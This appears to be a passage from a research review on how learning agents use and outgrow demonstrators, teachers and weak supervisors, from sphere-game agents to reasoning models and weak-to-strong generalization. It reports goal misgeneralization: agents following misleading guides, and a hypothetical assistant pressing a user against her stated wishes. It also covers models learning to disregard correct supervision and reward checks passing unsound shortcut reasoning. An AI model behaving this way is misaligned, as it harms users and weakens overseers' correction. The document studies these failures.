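The demonstrator must also be able to do more than the learner could learn to do alone. This may explain why experts didn't help new agents in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, even with Ndousse and colleagues' prediction task. Agents that couldn't see the expert completed 15.4 achievements per episode, almost as many as the expert, so they had little to learn from it. The agents also spent little time within sight of one another. When the researchers added a reward for staying close, the agents did so, but their reward from the game itself fell,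 probably because staying together left less time for exploring and gathering resources.

Good demonstrators have to be common enough for an agent to discover that following works. *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation* (2026) trained agents among five others, some of which headed directly for the target while the rest moved at random. The trained agents came to depend on the others only if at least two of the five headed directly for the target, and having more than two did not increase the dependence.

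Practising alone keeps an agent able to act for itself, but it doesn't make the agent better at spotting a bad guide. To learn that, the agent has to meet both good and bad guides during training and have some way to tell them apart. Borsa and colleagues' learner did well against a teacher with opposite interests, but the teacher was opposed to it in every episode. The learner could therefore follow a fixed rule of taking the fruit the teacher didn't take, without ever having to work out which kind of teacher it was facing.

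## Agents that outgrow a demonstrator and agents that cannot doubt one

In one training run, DeepMind's agent in the sphere game stopped needing its expert. The designers then changed the training so that it would keep needing one, and the resulting agent followed bad guides as readily as good ones.

### An expert that disappears

Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind wanted an agent that could watch a demonstration once and then repeat it alone. The earlier Goal Cycle learners could follow an expert but couldn't remember its route once it had gone. The team therefore made the expert vanish and reappear at random during each episode, on average between 2 and 40 times in 1,800 steps. During the gaps, an agent could collect points only if it remembered the route.

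The expert was a scripted bot that knew the correct order. The agent sensed its surroundings with simulated laser beams and also received the reward from its previous step as an input. Its network had a memory that carried information from one step to the next. Because the network was fixed after training, the agent could store anything it then learned about a new order only in that memory.

To measure how much an agent gained from the expert, the team tested it three times on each task: with the expert present throughout, with the expert present for the first half only, and alone. If the agent's scores in these tests are A_full, A_half and A_solo, and the expert's own score is E, the cultural transmission score is

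CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

Suppose the expert scores 20 points. Three idealised agents would get these results:

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows but doesn't remember | 20 | 10 | 0 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 |
| Works independently | 20 | 20 | 20 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 |

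The CT score measures how much an agent depends on the expert, not how well it plays. An agent that ignores the expert and earns nothing scores zero. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, new agents scored −0.056, or −0.010 with an extra prediction task, because they did almost as well alone as the expert did. A CT score near zero is therefore hard to interpret without the agent's points.

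### Four phases of training

Bhoopchand and colleagues first trained the agent on a fixed kind of task, with four spheres in a small, flat world without obstacles. The order and the positions of the spheres still changed from episode to episode. The training went through four phases:

1. The agent learned to move about and explore, but its points hardly improved.
2. It learned to follow the bot. CT rose to 0.75, the value for pure following.
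3. It began to remember the order and to continue when the bot was hidden. CT approached 1 and the agent's points kept rising.
4. It learned to find the order by itself. CT fell back towards 0, while its points rose further.

In the fourth phase, the agent tried an order, worked out the correct one from the rewards, and repeated it for the rest of the episode. It became more efficient than the bot, which always went through the centre of each sphere even though touching the edge was enough.

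With only four spheres, this kind of testing takes at most one mistake if the agent draws the right conclusion. Each sphere in the loop has two neighbours, either of which may come next, and one sphere opposite it. A penalty means the agent has just moved between two opposite spheres, which is enough to work out the whole loop. With a fifth sphere, one mistake may no longer be enough.

The agent still needed the expert to get this far. When Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent without an expert, on a harder version of the task with five spheres, it learned to avoid the spheres altogether. Following the expert bot apparently taught the agent that the spheres were worth visiting in some order, and reinforcement learning then improved on that.

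The agent stopped relying on the bot because it could quickly find out for itself anything the bot could show it. The bot was as accurate in the fourth phase as in the second. For guidance about how to do a task, this is a reasonable way for a demonstrator to lose influence.

### Keeping the agent dependent

Bhoopchand and colleagues were studying how agents learn from demonstrations, so they kept the agent using them by making the tasks harder as it improved. In one experiment, they changed only the size of the world. Whenever CT passed 0.8, the largest world in training grew by a metre, from 16 metres across at the start to 37 at the end. CT rose to nearly 1 and then stayed above 0.7, and the agent never entered the fourth phase.

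The bot knew the order in every world, large or small. Larger worlds probably made the difference because each wrong guess meant a longer journey as well as a lost point when an agent searched for the order itself, so the bot's knowledge stayed useful.

For the final agent, Bhoopchand and colleagues varied seven features of the task: the size of the world, two features of the terrain, two kinds of obstacle, the bot's speed and how often the bot came and went. The program widened the range of a feature when CT rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when CT fell below 0.75. Training took more than 300 hours. They considered a version of the agent for analysis only if its average training CT was at least 0.80.

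This procedure selects for agents that depend on the bot. An agent that had outgrown the bot and one that was hopelessly lost would both have a CT near zero. The program would have made the tasks easier for both, and the final choice would have excluded both. This was sensible given what the team wanted to study. But when its guide is wrong, an agent needs the skill that emerged in the fourth phase, checking an order against the rewards.

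None of the seven features was whether the bot's order was correct. It could be slow, or absent, but it was never mistaken.

### Following a bad guide

The final agent copied faithfully. In 1,000 trials, every correct loop it completed went in the direction the bot had shown, although the reverse would have earned just as much. It also learned from recordings of a human player, which it had never encountered in training. On simple tasks with four spheres, its CT with these recordings reached 0.85.

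The agent could also follow a clumsy guide. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes tests in which the researchers added random noise to the bot's movements. The agent could still work out the order and remember it with up to 30% noise, and could follow the bot successfully with 50%. This is a narrow kind of tolerance for unreliable guides, because the noise makes the bot wander on its way to the right sphere without changing which sphere it is heading for. The agent therefore had to make out a noisy demonstration, but did not have to check whether it was correct.

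In another test, the bot followed the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent followed the bot onto the wrong route, although it had been collecting points on the correct one and would have kept repeating that route if the bot had disappeared.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired the same agent with an anti-expert, a bot that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than a policy that acted at random. An agent that follows an anti-expert into ten spheres gains one point for the first and loses one for each of the other nine, scoring −8 in total. Shah and colleagues note that doing nothing or acting randomly would usually earn 0 or 1.

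The agent received each of those penalties as an input, so in principle it could have noticed that something was wrong. It would have lost little by leaving early, because the first penalty from following an anti-expert gives as much information about the correct order as a wrong guess of the agent's own. An agent with the skills of the fourth phase could have used that information.

Shah and colleagues contrast this with a simpler failure. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. With the anti-expert, it still crossed difficult terrain and tracked its partner skilfully, but toward the wrong goal. They call this second kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system that learned from correct feedback keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend.

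### Why training could not tell the two goals apart

Two rules would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. One is "follow the partner and repeat its route". The other is "visit the spheres in the rewarded order, using the partner as a clue to that order". When the partner is always right, both rules lead to the same spheres. They still do when the partner is hidden, because the remembered route is also correct. Both rules therefore earn the same reward, which is the only basis on which training compares policies.

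The rule the agent ends up with then depends on chance and on what its network learns most easily. Shah and colleagues stress that they are claiming only that training does nothing to exclude the bad outcome, not that it will happen.

The reward input did not help, because during training it carried no information about the partner. An agent penalized beside a near-perfect bot had probably entered the wrong sphere by its own mistake, and its best response was to get back behind the bot. If the network learned anything from such penalties, it may have been to follow the bot more closely.

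Adding an occasional bad guide might not have been enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the situations that separate two goals are rare. Suppose total reward in an episode runs from 0 to 1 and 1% of training episodes contain a wrong guide. An agent that always follows the guide, but is otherwise perfect, loses at most 1 in each of those episodes, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and training that stops within 0.01 of it can produce this agent. The agent would look nearly perfect until bad guides became common.

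Their own examples contain no demonstrators. In one, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, and may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. But the argument also applies to the sphere game, because it requires only two goals that rarely call for different behavior in training.

### Training with varied demonstrators

As a remedy, Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training an agent with noisy and differently motivated experts, so that always following an expert loses points in a large share of episodes. The agent would have to learn what to take from each expert and when to explore alone.

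Shah and colleagues tried the same idea in a video game called CoinRun, where the player runs from left to right past obstacles towards a coin, normally at the far end. Agents trained on the normal version learned to run to the end and usually ignored a coin placed in the middle. Randomly placing the coin within the last 20% of the level during training was enough to teach agents to go to the coin wherever it was.

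That is encouraging, but demonstrators are harder to judge. A CoinRun agent can see where the coin is, whereas a wrong guide looks just like a right one until the agent starts receiving penalties. Human players of the sphere game see each figure's score above its head, but the agent's sensors don't show these scores, so the agent's only evidence about its partner is its own rewards.

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest later test of the remedy. The researchers wanted each generation of agents to learn from its predecessors and improve on them, which requires more than copying. During training, the agents watched an "oracle" that knew the solution, but the researchers deliberately corrupted part of what it knew. The oracle therefore acted purposefully on partly false information, more like a mistaken expert than a bot with shaky movements.

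In the simplest task, agents had to reproduce a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits. They gained a point for each correct digit and lost a point for a wrong one, which also ended the attempt. Over four attempts, the chance of seeing the oracle at any moment fell from 100% to two thirds, one third and finally zero. In the tests, agents from the previous generation took the oracle's place.

Agents trained with very accurate oracles improved less over the generations, which Cook and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on others, while agents trained with very random oracles never learned to use others properly. With a suitable amount of noise in between, later generations surpassed the oracles. The best amount depended on the task. In a navigation game related to Goal Cycle, where agents had to find and follow a partner, training worked best with more accurate, though still imperfect, oracles.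 Even there, performance usually dropped slightly in the last attempt or two, when the agents were mostly alone.

These results support part of the remedy. Imperfect guides during training can stop an agent from depending on them too much. But Cook and colleagues fixed the noise level for each training run, so an agent could succeed by learning one general degree of caution, without distinguishing a good oracle from a bad one. None of the oracles was an anti-expert. In the digit task, agents could observe several members of the previous generation at once, but the researchers had sorted these by performance, so an agent could learn to trust whoever came first on the list.

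In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2022) trained an agent only to maximise payoff in a cooperative game. It learned to copy neighbours who were doing well and to balance copying with learning on its own. This suggests that variety can produce selective copying when an agent has some sign of who is succeeding.

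A variety of teachers doesn't guarantee that a learner will choose well, though. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) describes simple learners with several teachers. When a teacher was wrong, it recommended the worst available action. The learners came to prefer low-reward teachers.

Experts with different objectives can be poor models to copy but still good sources of information, so an agent that ignores them all can miss something useful. In simulations, *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation* (2023) found that a learner earns more when the agents it learns from have goals similar to its own. But *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) uses a game for human players in which a character with a different goal can help. The player has to reach a treasure chest behind a coloured barrier, and only one of several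 identical wizards holds the amulet that opens it. A character heading for a different chest may need the same amulet, so the player can watch which wizard that character visits, get the amulet there, and then head for their own chest.

The range of demonstrators used in training also has to be broad enough. Shah and colleagues consider this the core difficulty with varied training, because designers must anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment. An agent trained with noisy bots and bots that follow a different order might still trust a bot that is correct for 900 steps and then changes its behavior.

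### Asking for help instead

An agent could also ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, so its designers would not have to foresee every kind of bad guide. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent with the coin at the far end of the level, then moved the coin and let the agent hand over control for a step whenever it seemed uncertain. A second agent, trained on the changed game, acted as the supervisor.

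Help improved performance, but agents that asked for it when unsure of their next action mostly asked too late. They ran past the coin, reached the wall at the far end and only then started asking. Asking at random moments worked much better, probably because help came before the mistake. Methods that looked for unusual features in the scene did only about as well as random asking.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's network didn't represent the coin. Running to the right had always been enough during training, so the agent could succeed without representing what it was running towards. Something similar may have happened in the sphere game. If the DeepMind agent's network never learned to link penalties with its partner's reliability, a rule that calls for help when the agent is uncertain would not trigger while the partner was misleading it. Asking for help also shifts the problem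 of trust from the partner to the supervisor, whose advice in these experiments was usually good.

### Whether honest people would lose out

An agent trained to doubt bad guides might also doubt good ones. In the extreme case, agents trained with Cook and colleagues' most random oracles never learned to make use of others. Even an agent that reasons perfectly could doubt good guides to a lesser degree because of the mix of guides it had in training.

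Suppose a good guide enters the wrong sphere 5% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. One agent trained with 95% good guides, and another with an even mix. Both now see a new guide make one mistake. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the guide is good should be

first agent: (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

second agent: (0.50 × 0.05) / (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.80) ≈ 0.06

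Each answer is right for the guides that the agent trained with. But if 95% of the people it meets in use are good guides, the second agent will dismiss people who are probably good guides. It may also stop watching them and miss the evidence that would restore its trust. Designers have a reason to include many bad guides in training, because the agent may learn nothing from rare ones, but including many makes it too suspicious of ordinary people. Showing the agent a few demonstrations from each guide before it decides would reduce the problem, because a longer record outweighs its starting assumption.

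The agent could also learn the wrong signs of unreliability. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* notes that the recorded human player took a few seconds to get going and didn't repeat exactly the same path on each loop. If the unreliable guides in training are the ones that hesitate and wobble, an agent may learn to discount any guide that does so. It would then distrust an honest person who knew the order, and might still trust an anti-expert who moved smoothly. This would be goal misgeneralization again, with "follow the confident mover" in place of "follow the partner". The designers could guard against it by training with some clumsy guides who are right and some fluent ones who are wrong.

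Abdel Sadek and colleagues' preferred training method treats the two kinds of mistake more evenly. A second program keeps choosing training situations where the agent has high *regret*, which is the gap between the reward it got and the reward the best policy could have got in the same situation. Regret is high when an agent that follows everyone is paired with an anti-expert. It is also high when an agent that follows nobody is paired with a good expert, at least where finding the order alone loses a lot of reward. The program would therefore keep choosing situations that penalize whichever mistake the agent was making.

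They prove that an agent that nearly minimises its worst-case regret will also perform nearly as well as possible under any mix of the available situations. In their experiments with mazes and other grid worlds, regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training, but sometimes failed. The basic proof assumes that the agent knows which situation it is in. An agent that can't at first tell a good guide from a bad one will have some unavoidable regret, and the guarantee weakens accordingly. Preparing for the worst mix of guides may also make the agent more cautious than necessary among mostly honest people.

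The method also needs trustworthy rewards in situations where the two goals conflict. This is easy in the sphere game, because the program knows the correct order. It is much harder when a person's wishes determine what counts as success. Suppose someone leads the agent through the spheres in an unexpected order because they want that order. An agent trained with the proposed remedy would have learned to treat that person as an expert with a different objective, and to return to its own objective.

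Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example of where this could lead. An assistant program learns to schedule a woman's social life by booking restaurants, which is what she wants until a pandemic begins. She then asks for a video call, and the program tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant instead. Training with bad restaurant critics would not have prevented this, since her request wasn't advice about restaurants.

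A fair test of the remedy would therefore have to measure how often the agent follows a fluent guide who is wrong and how often it abandons a clumsy one who is right. It would also need a range of people as guides. The DeepMind experiments used only one human demonstrator, a member of the research team.

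## Training methods that reduce the teacher's influence as the learner improves

DeepMind's agent outgrew its expert in the sphere game without anyone intending it to, but other developers design their training to make this happen. A teacher helps most at the start, when a learner on its own would rarely earn a reward, but a learner that keeps copying can't become much better than its teacher. Many training methods therefore rely heavily on the teacher at first, then reduce its influence either on a schedule or according to some measure of whether the teacher or the learner is doing better.

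DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) showed that the network that best predicts experts' moves is not necessarily the strongest player. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. For comparison, the team trained a similar network on records of human games. This network predicted professional players' moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

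Go suits this approach because the rules determine who won, and an agent playing itself always has an opponent of its own strength. A robot arm that moves at random may never pick up a block, let alone stack several, so it needs someone to show it how.

### Copying only the actions that look better

In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack blocks using 100 demonstrations that a person recorded in virtual reality. The demonstrator sometimes dropped a block, so the researchers didn't want the arm to copy everything.

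Their program has two networks. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on with its own policy. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, and adds an imitation loss:

L = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² × 1[Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))]

Here aᵢ is the demonstrator's action and π(sᵢ) is the action the learner would take in the same situation. The first part is ordinary behaviour cloning, which penalizes the distance between the two. The second part, the *Q-filter*, equals 1 when the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the learner's and 0 otherwise, so the learner copies a demonstrated action only while it estimates that action to be better than its own.

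Suppose the arm loses a point for every step until a block is in place, with no discounting. The demonstrator lowers the gripper by 3 cm, after which the learner would need 20 more steps. The learner would have lowered it by 1 cm and needed 30. An accurate critic would assign these actions values of −20 and −30, so the demonstration passes the filter, and a loss of (1 − 3)² = 4 pulls the learner towards the demonstrator's action. If the learner later finds a movement worth −15, the loss from this demonstration drops to zero.

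If the critic wrongly rates the learner's 1 cm movement at −18, the filter drops the demonstration, even though the demonstration is as good as before. Practice can correct this mistake, because the critic lowers its estimate after the arm makes the movement and takes 30 steps. But the arm has to reach that situation first. If the situation occurs halfway through building a tower and the arm never gets that far, the critic may keep overrating the learner's action.

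Nair and colleagues compared their method with one that cloned the demonstrations first and then switched to reinforcement learning. The critic was still untrained at the switch, and its poor estimates destroyed the cloned policy almost immediately. Their method stacked three blocks 99% of the time, while cloning alone succeeded 1% of the time and reinforcement learning without demonstrations never did. The best version for six blocks, which gave a reward for each block placed and started some practice partway through a demonstration, succeeded 32% of the time. The filter sped up learning with three blocks but gave mixed results with taller towers.

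Later results with the filter were also mixed. *SCAPE* (2021) notes that the filter's abrupt switching on and off can make training oscillate. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), every result was worse with the filter than with a smooth reduction in the teacher's weight, possibly because the critic's early errors led the filter to discard useful guidance. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a margin, so that the learner ignores a demonstration only if its own action looks clearly better. A margin of 20% would have kept the demonstration in the example, since −20 is within 20% of −18.

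### Turning the teacher down over time

A developer can also reduce the teacher's weight everywhere at once. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018), the teacher is an agent that has already finished training. The student acts for itself, and at each step the program compares its choice with what the teacher would have done. The loss at training step *k* is

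loss = reinforcement learning loss + λₖ × H(π_T, π_S)

H is the cross-entropy −Σ π_T(a) log π_S(a), summed over the possible actions. It is smallest when the student gives each action the same probability as the teacher does. The weight λₖ sets how much matching the teacher matters.

The weight on the teacher has to fall because otherwise the student keeps copying some of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose going right earns one point and going left earns nothing, but the teacher goes left 80% of the time. With a weight of 1, the student that minimises the combined loss goes right only 45% of the time, however long it trains. With a weight of 0.1 it goes right 92% of the time, and with a weight of 0 it always goes right.

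Schmitt and colleagues found the same pattern in a set of 30 three-dimensional games, where 100 points means human-level play. Their teacher was a small network that scored 39.7. The student was a larger network trained for 10 billion frames.

| Weight on the teacher | Student's final score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| 1 throughout | 41.2 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 59.4 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
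| Falls from 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 53.1 |
| Adjusted automatically | 56.9 |

A student trained with a constant weight on its teacher ended up barely better than the teacher and well below a student that had no teacher. The timing of the reduction also mattered, and the researchers couldn't have known the best schedule in advance. To adjust the weight automatically, they trained many students with slightly different weights and had those doing badly copy the networks and settings of better ones. When each game had its own teacher, the one for laser tag against a single opponent had learned nothing, and this procedure soon reduced its weight to zero. The student still learned the game, apparently from the teacher for the version with three opponents.

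In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) adjust the expert's share of control during a single training run. The expert and the learner take turns controlling the agent for blocks of 100 steps, and a number between 0 and 1 sets the expert's share of the blocks. The share rises when the expert's blocks earn more reward than the learner's by a certain margin, and falls otherwise. The method needs whole blocks because the result of a single action depends mostly on what follows it.

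The margin penalizes use of the expert, so an expert has to be clearly better than the learner to keep its share of control. Without the margin, the program would not change the share when the expert and learner were equally skilled. When Affinita and colleagues removed it, the expert still had some control at the end of training in 13 of 25 tasks.

The expert's share of control fell faster when the expert was worse. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, an expert with an accurate model of the cart lost all control after 9.8 million steps, while one that underestimated the weights by 90% lost it after 2.2 million. Even a failing expert could be useful. In another test, the expert never made it across a slippery frozen lake full of holes because it planned as if the ice weren't slippery. The learner kept the expert's general route but stayed further from the holes,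 and it arrived 98.5% of the time. A learner trained by reinforcement learning without the expert never left the start.

### Expert solutions for reasoning models

Developers face the same choice when they train language models to solve problems by writing out their reasoning. A program can check the final answers to many math problems, so the model can learn by trial and error, getting one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. But it learns nothing this way from problems it never solves. It can also learn from worked solutions, which in recent experiments mostly come from a stronger model, such as DeepSeek's R1, rather than from people.

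*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined the two in a method called LUFFY. For each problem, LUFFY groups one expert solution with seven of the model's own attempts. It then makes each solution more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average. If all seven attempts fail, the average is 1/8 and the expert solution has an advantage of 0.875. If three succeed, the average is 0.5 and the expert solution counts as much as each of the model's own correct ones. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the expert has no influence. The expert's influence therefore falls on each problem as the model gets better at it, without a preset schedule.

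The model in the main experiment averaged 50.1% on six sets of mathematical problems after training with LUFFY, compared with 45.5% after reinforcement learning without expert solutions. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, earned no reward on a hard set of problems when it trained alone, but improved steadily with LUFFY.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, describe CHORD, which is closer to kickstarting. Its loss is

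loss = (1 − μ) × reinforcement learning loss + μ × imitation loss

In one version, μ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 training steps. This version scored 60.8% on a set of competition problems, compared with 52.1% for reinforcement learning alone. Keeping μ fixed did worse than lowering it, and sometimes worse than training without an expert. Zhang and colleagues also tried setting μ from the model's average reward, so that the expert's influence would fade as the model improved, but this worked only after a lot of tuning.

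In a second version, μ stays at 0.1 and the program weights each token of the expert's solution by p(1 − p), where *p* is the probability that the model would have written that token. The weight is highest when *p* is 0.5 and falls toward zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The model has little to learn from tokens it would almost certainly have written, and Zhang and colleagues worry that very unlikely ones would disrupt what it already does well. This version scored 62.5%.

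LUFFY treats surprising tokens in the opposite way, because Yan and colleagues think they may carry the skills the model lacks. CHORD's rule gives a token with a probability of 50% about 25 times the weight of a token with a probability of 1%, while LUFFY's rule gives it only 1.7 times the weight. The two teams thus disagree about whether a learner should discount guidance because it is unexpected, and their results don't settle the question, since the papers differ in many other ways.

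Both papers reported that their methods beat the usual procedure of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) showed that many such comparisons were faulty. A bug in widely used training software discarded most of the data in each update during the imitation stage, and a second bug weighted the remainder wrongly. With both fixed, the usual procedure averaged 57.0% on LUFFY's six sets of problems, compared with the 53.2% reported for the best of five mixed methods. With Llama 3.1 8B the gap was larger, at 43.7% against 21.5% on five of the sets. Limozin and colleagues didn't test CHORD, but they list it among the methods whose comparisons may need checking.

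This correction removes most of the evidence that a gradual change beats an abrupt one, but it doesn't count against reducing the expert's influence. As Zhang and colleagues point out, imitating first and then switching is also a schedule, with μ at 1 and then at 0. A model that has first learned properly from the expert starts reinforcement learning with many correct answers to build on, whereas the mixed methods have to teach it the basics and refine them at the same time. Limozin and colleagues leave open whether mixing would still help after a proper imitation stage.

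*MOER* (2026), a mixed method, gives the model the opening steps of an expert solution and lets it finish, providing fewer steps as training goes on. If the model's ending is wrong, the program substitutes the complete expert solution, so the model still learns from the expert wherever it fails.

### When a better teacher gives worse guidance

Another way to use a strong model is *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own solution and the teacher scores every token of it. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) found that a more capable teacher can produce a worse student. On 172 programming problems, the student's score rose from 7.10 to 13.55 out of 100 when its teacher was a copy of itself that had already improved through reinforcement learning. With either of two stronger models as the teacher, its score fell below 4.

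*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes that a teacher helps to the extent that its scores separate the student's right attempts from its wrong ones, and that a teacher very different from the student may give low scores to reasoning that was working.

Whether a step is good can also depend on who has to finish the solution. Suppose a teacher prefers to open with an algebraic trick and solves 95% of problems that way. A student that tries the trick usually gets lost and solves only 20%, compared with 50% using its own longer method. Following the teacher's advice now would make the student do worse. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies training the student to follow such advice as one of two common mistakes. The other is correcting successful attempts merely because the teacher would have solved the problem differently.

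*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proposes weighting each of the teacher's choices by how much it would raise the expected reward if the student then finished the solution alone. This is close to the Q-filter, whose critic also assumes that the student continues with its own policy. Under such a rule, a teacher can also gain influence as the student improves, because a trick the teacher uses can become worth copying once the student is able to finish it, say, 60% of the time.

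A stronger model can also be the wrong teacher for some problems. *Where Does the Teacher's Advantage Live?* (2026) let a teacher replace some of a student's tokens as the student worked. On problems that only the teacher could solve alone, this raised the student's accuracy from 6.5% to as much as 66.6%. On the few that only the student could solve, accuracy fell from 31% to 19%. This second result is weak evidence because the drop was from five successes to three in 16 attempts.

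### Strong students with weak supervisors

All these methods have a reward that shows when the learner has overtaken its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, considered what to do without such a reward. They were working at OpenAI on how people could supervise systems much more capable than themselves, which might, for example, write a million lines of code that nobody could follow.

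Since such systems didn't exist, the team let a small language model stand in for the people. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels alone. Finally, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

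If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that only reproduced its supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

When GPT-4 learned from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between them on standard language tasks. Burns and colleagues think this is possible because the strong model already has a good grasp of such tasks from its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task people want it to do.

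To recover more, they added a term that lets the student back its own answers against the supervisor's. For yes-or-no questions the loss is

loss = (1 − α) × H(supervisor's label, student's answer) + α × H(student's answer rounded to yes or no, student's answer)

H is again the cross-entropy, and α rises from zero early in training, so the supervisor's share of the loss falls. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the supervisor gives it 20%, and α is 0.75. The student's answer rounds to 100%, so the loss pulls the student towards 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100% = 80%. The student's answer therefore stays "yes", although the supervisor favours "no". With this term, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

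The calculation would be the same even if the supervisor were right, because the loss depends on how confident the student and supervisor are, not on which of them is correct. The loss helps when the student's confident answers are usually better than its supervisor's, as they were on these tasks. Otherwise, it trains the student to ignore good corrections.

The results were much poorer when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to learning what people want among those tested. Burns and colleagues also say their experiments may have been too easy in two ways. A future model may predict people's mistakes well enough to learn to imitate them, whereas GPT-4 was unlikely to be good at imitating a small model's errors. GPT-4 had also been trained on plenty of text by people who could do these tasks well, while a superhuman model would have no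 superhuman examples to train on.

### Why disagreement can mean improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

where all three are mean squared differences. The more a student still disagrees with its supervisor after training on the supervisor's labels, the more it has improved on them.

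A small example shows how a student can be more accurate than its supervisor. A drive takes 10 minutes every day, but the supervisor labels it as 8 minutes on Monday and 14 on Tuesday, so the supervisor's mean squared error is (4 + 16) / 2 = 10. The student understands that it is the same drive and can give only one answer for both days. The answer that fits the labels best is their average, 11, which differs from each label by 3, so the mean squared disagreement is 9. The student's own squared error is 1, which is exactly 10 − 9. The student couldn't reproduce the supervisor's inconsistency, so that part of the error disappeared, but it did learn the one minute by which the labels were too high on average.

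The proof assumes that the correct answers are among those the student can give. Suppose that Tuesday is market day and the drive really takes 8 minutes on Monday and 14 on Tuesday. The supervisor is now perfect, but a student that can't tell the days apart still answers 11. The disagreement is still 9, but now all of it is the student's error. Disagreement therefore indicates improvement only if there are other grounds to believe that the student understands the task. The proof also assumes that the set of possible students is *convex*, meaning that the average of any two is also a possible student. This holds when training adjusts only the last layer of a network.

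Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to tasks where the student chooses between categories. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training too long on the supervisor's labels, because a student flexible enough to memorise that Monday means 8 and Tuesday means 14 would learn the supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) suggests that the student may not need to be the stronger model, because having only a few labels already prevents it from copying its supervisor exactly.

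Two other papers from 2026 try to use only the useful part of a weak model's supervision. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor that uses the weak model's internal activity to identify which of its labels are likely to be correct, and gives the student only those. The student can then supervise a still stronger model, and this chain worked better than having the weakest model supervise the strongest directly. *Allspark* (2026) describes several methods that transfer what a weak model has learned instead of how it behaves. One of them compares the weak model before and after reinforcement learning. If training raised the weak model's probability of taking a step from 10% to 30%, the strong student earns a reward of log(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 1.1 for taking that step. The student learns which direction to change in, without being limited by the weak model's overall ability.

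### When the check is wrong

Every method here needs a check independent of the teacher to determine who is right, and a fault in that check can make the learner discard correct guidance. In LUFFY, the check is a program that compares final answers. Suppose a model finds a shortcut that reaches the right answer to a training problem through unsound reasoning. If all seven of its attempts use the shortcut, they all earn full reward and the advantage of the expert's sound solution falls to zero. Training then doesn't push the model toward the sound method, and the model will fail on problems where the shortcut doesn't work.

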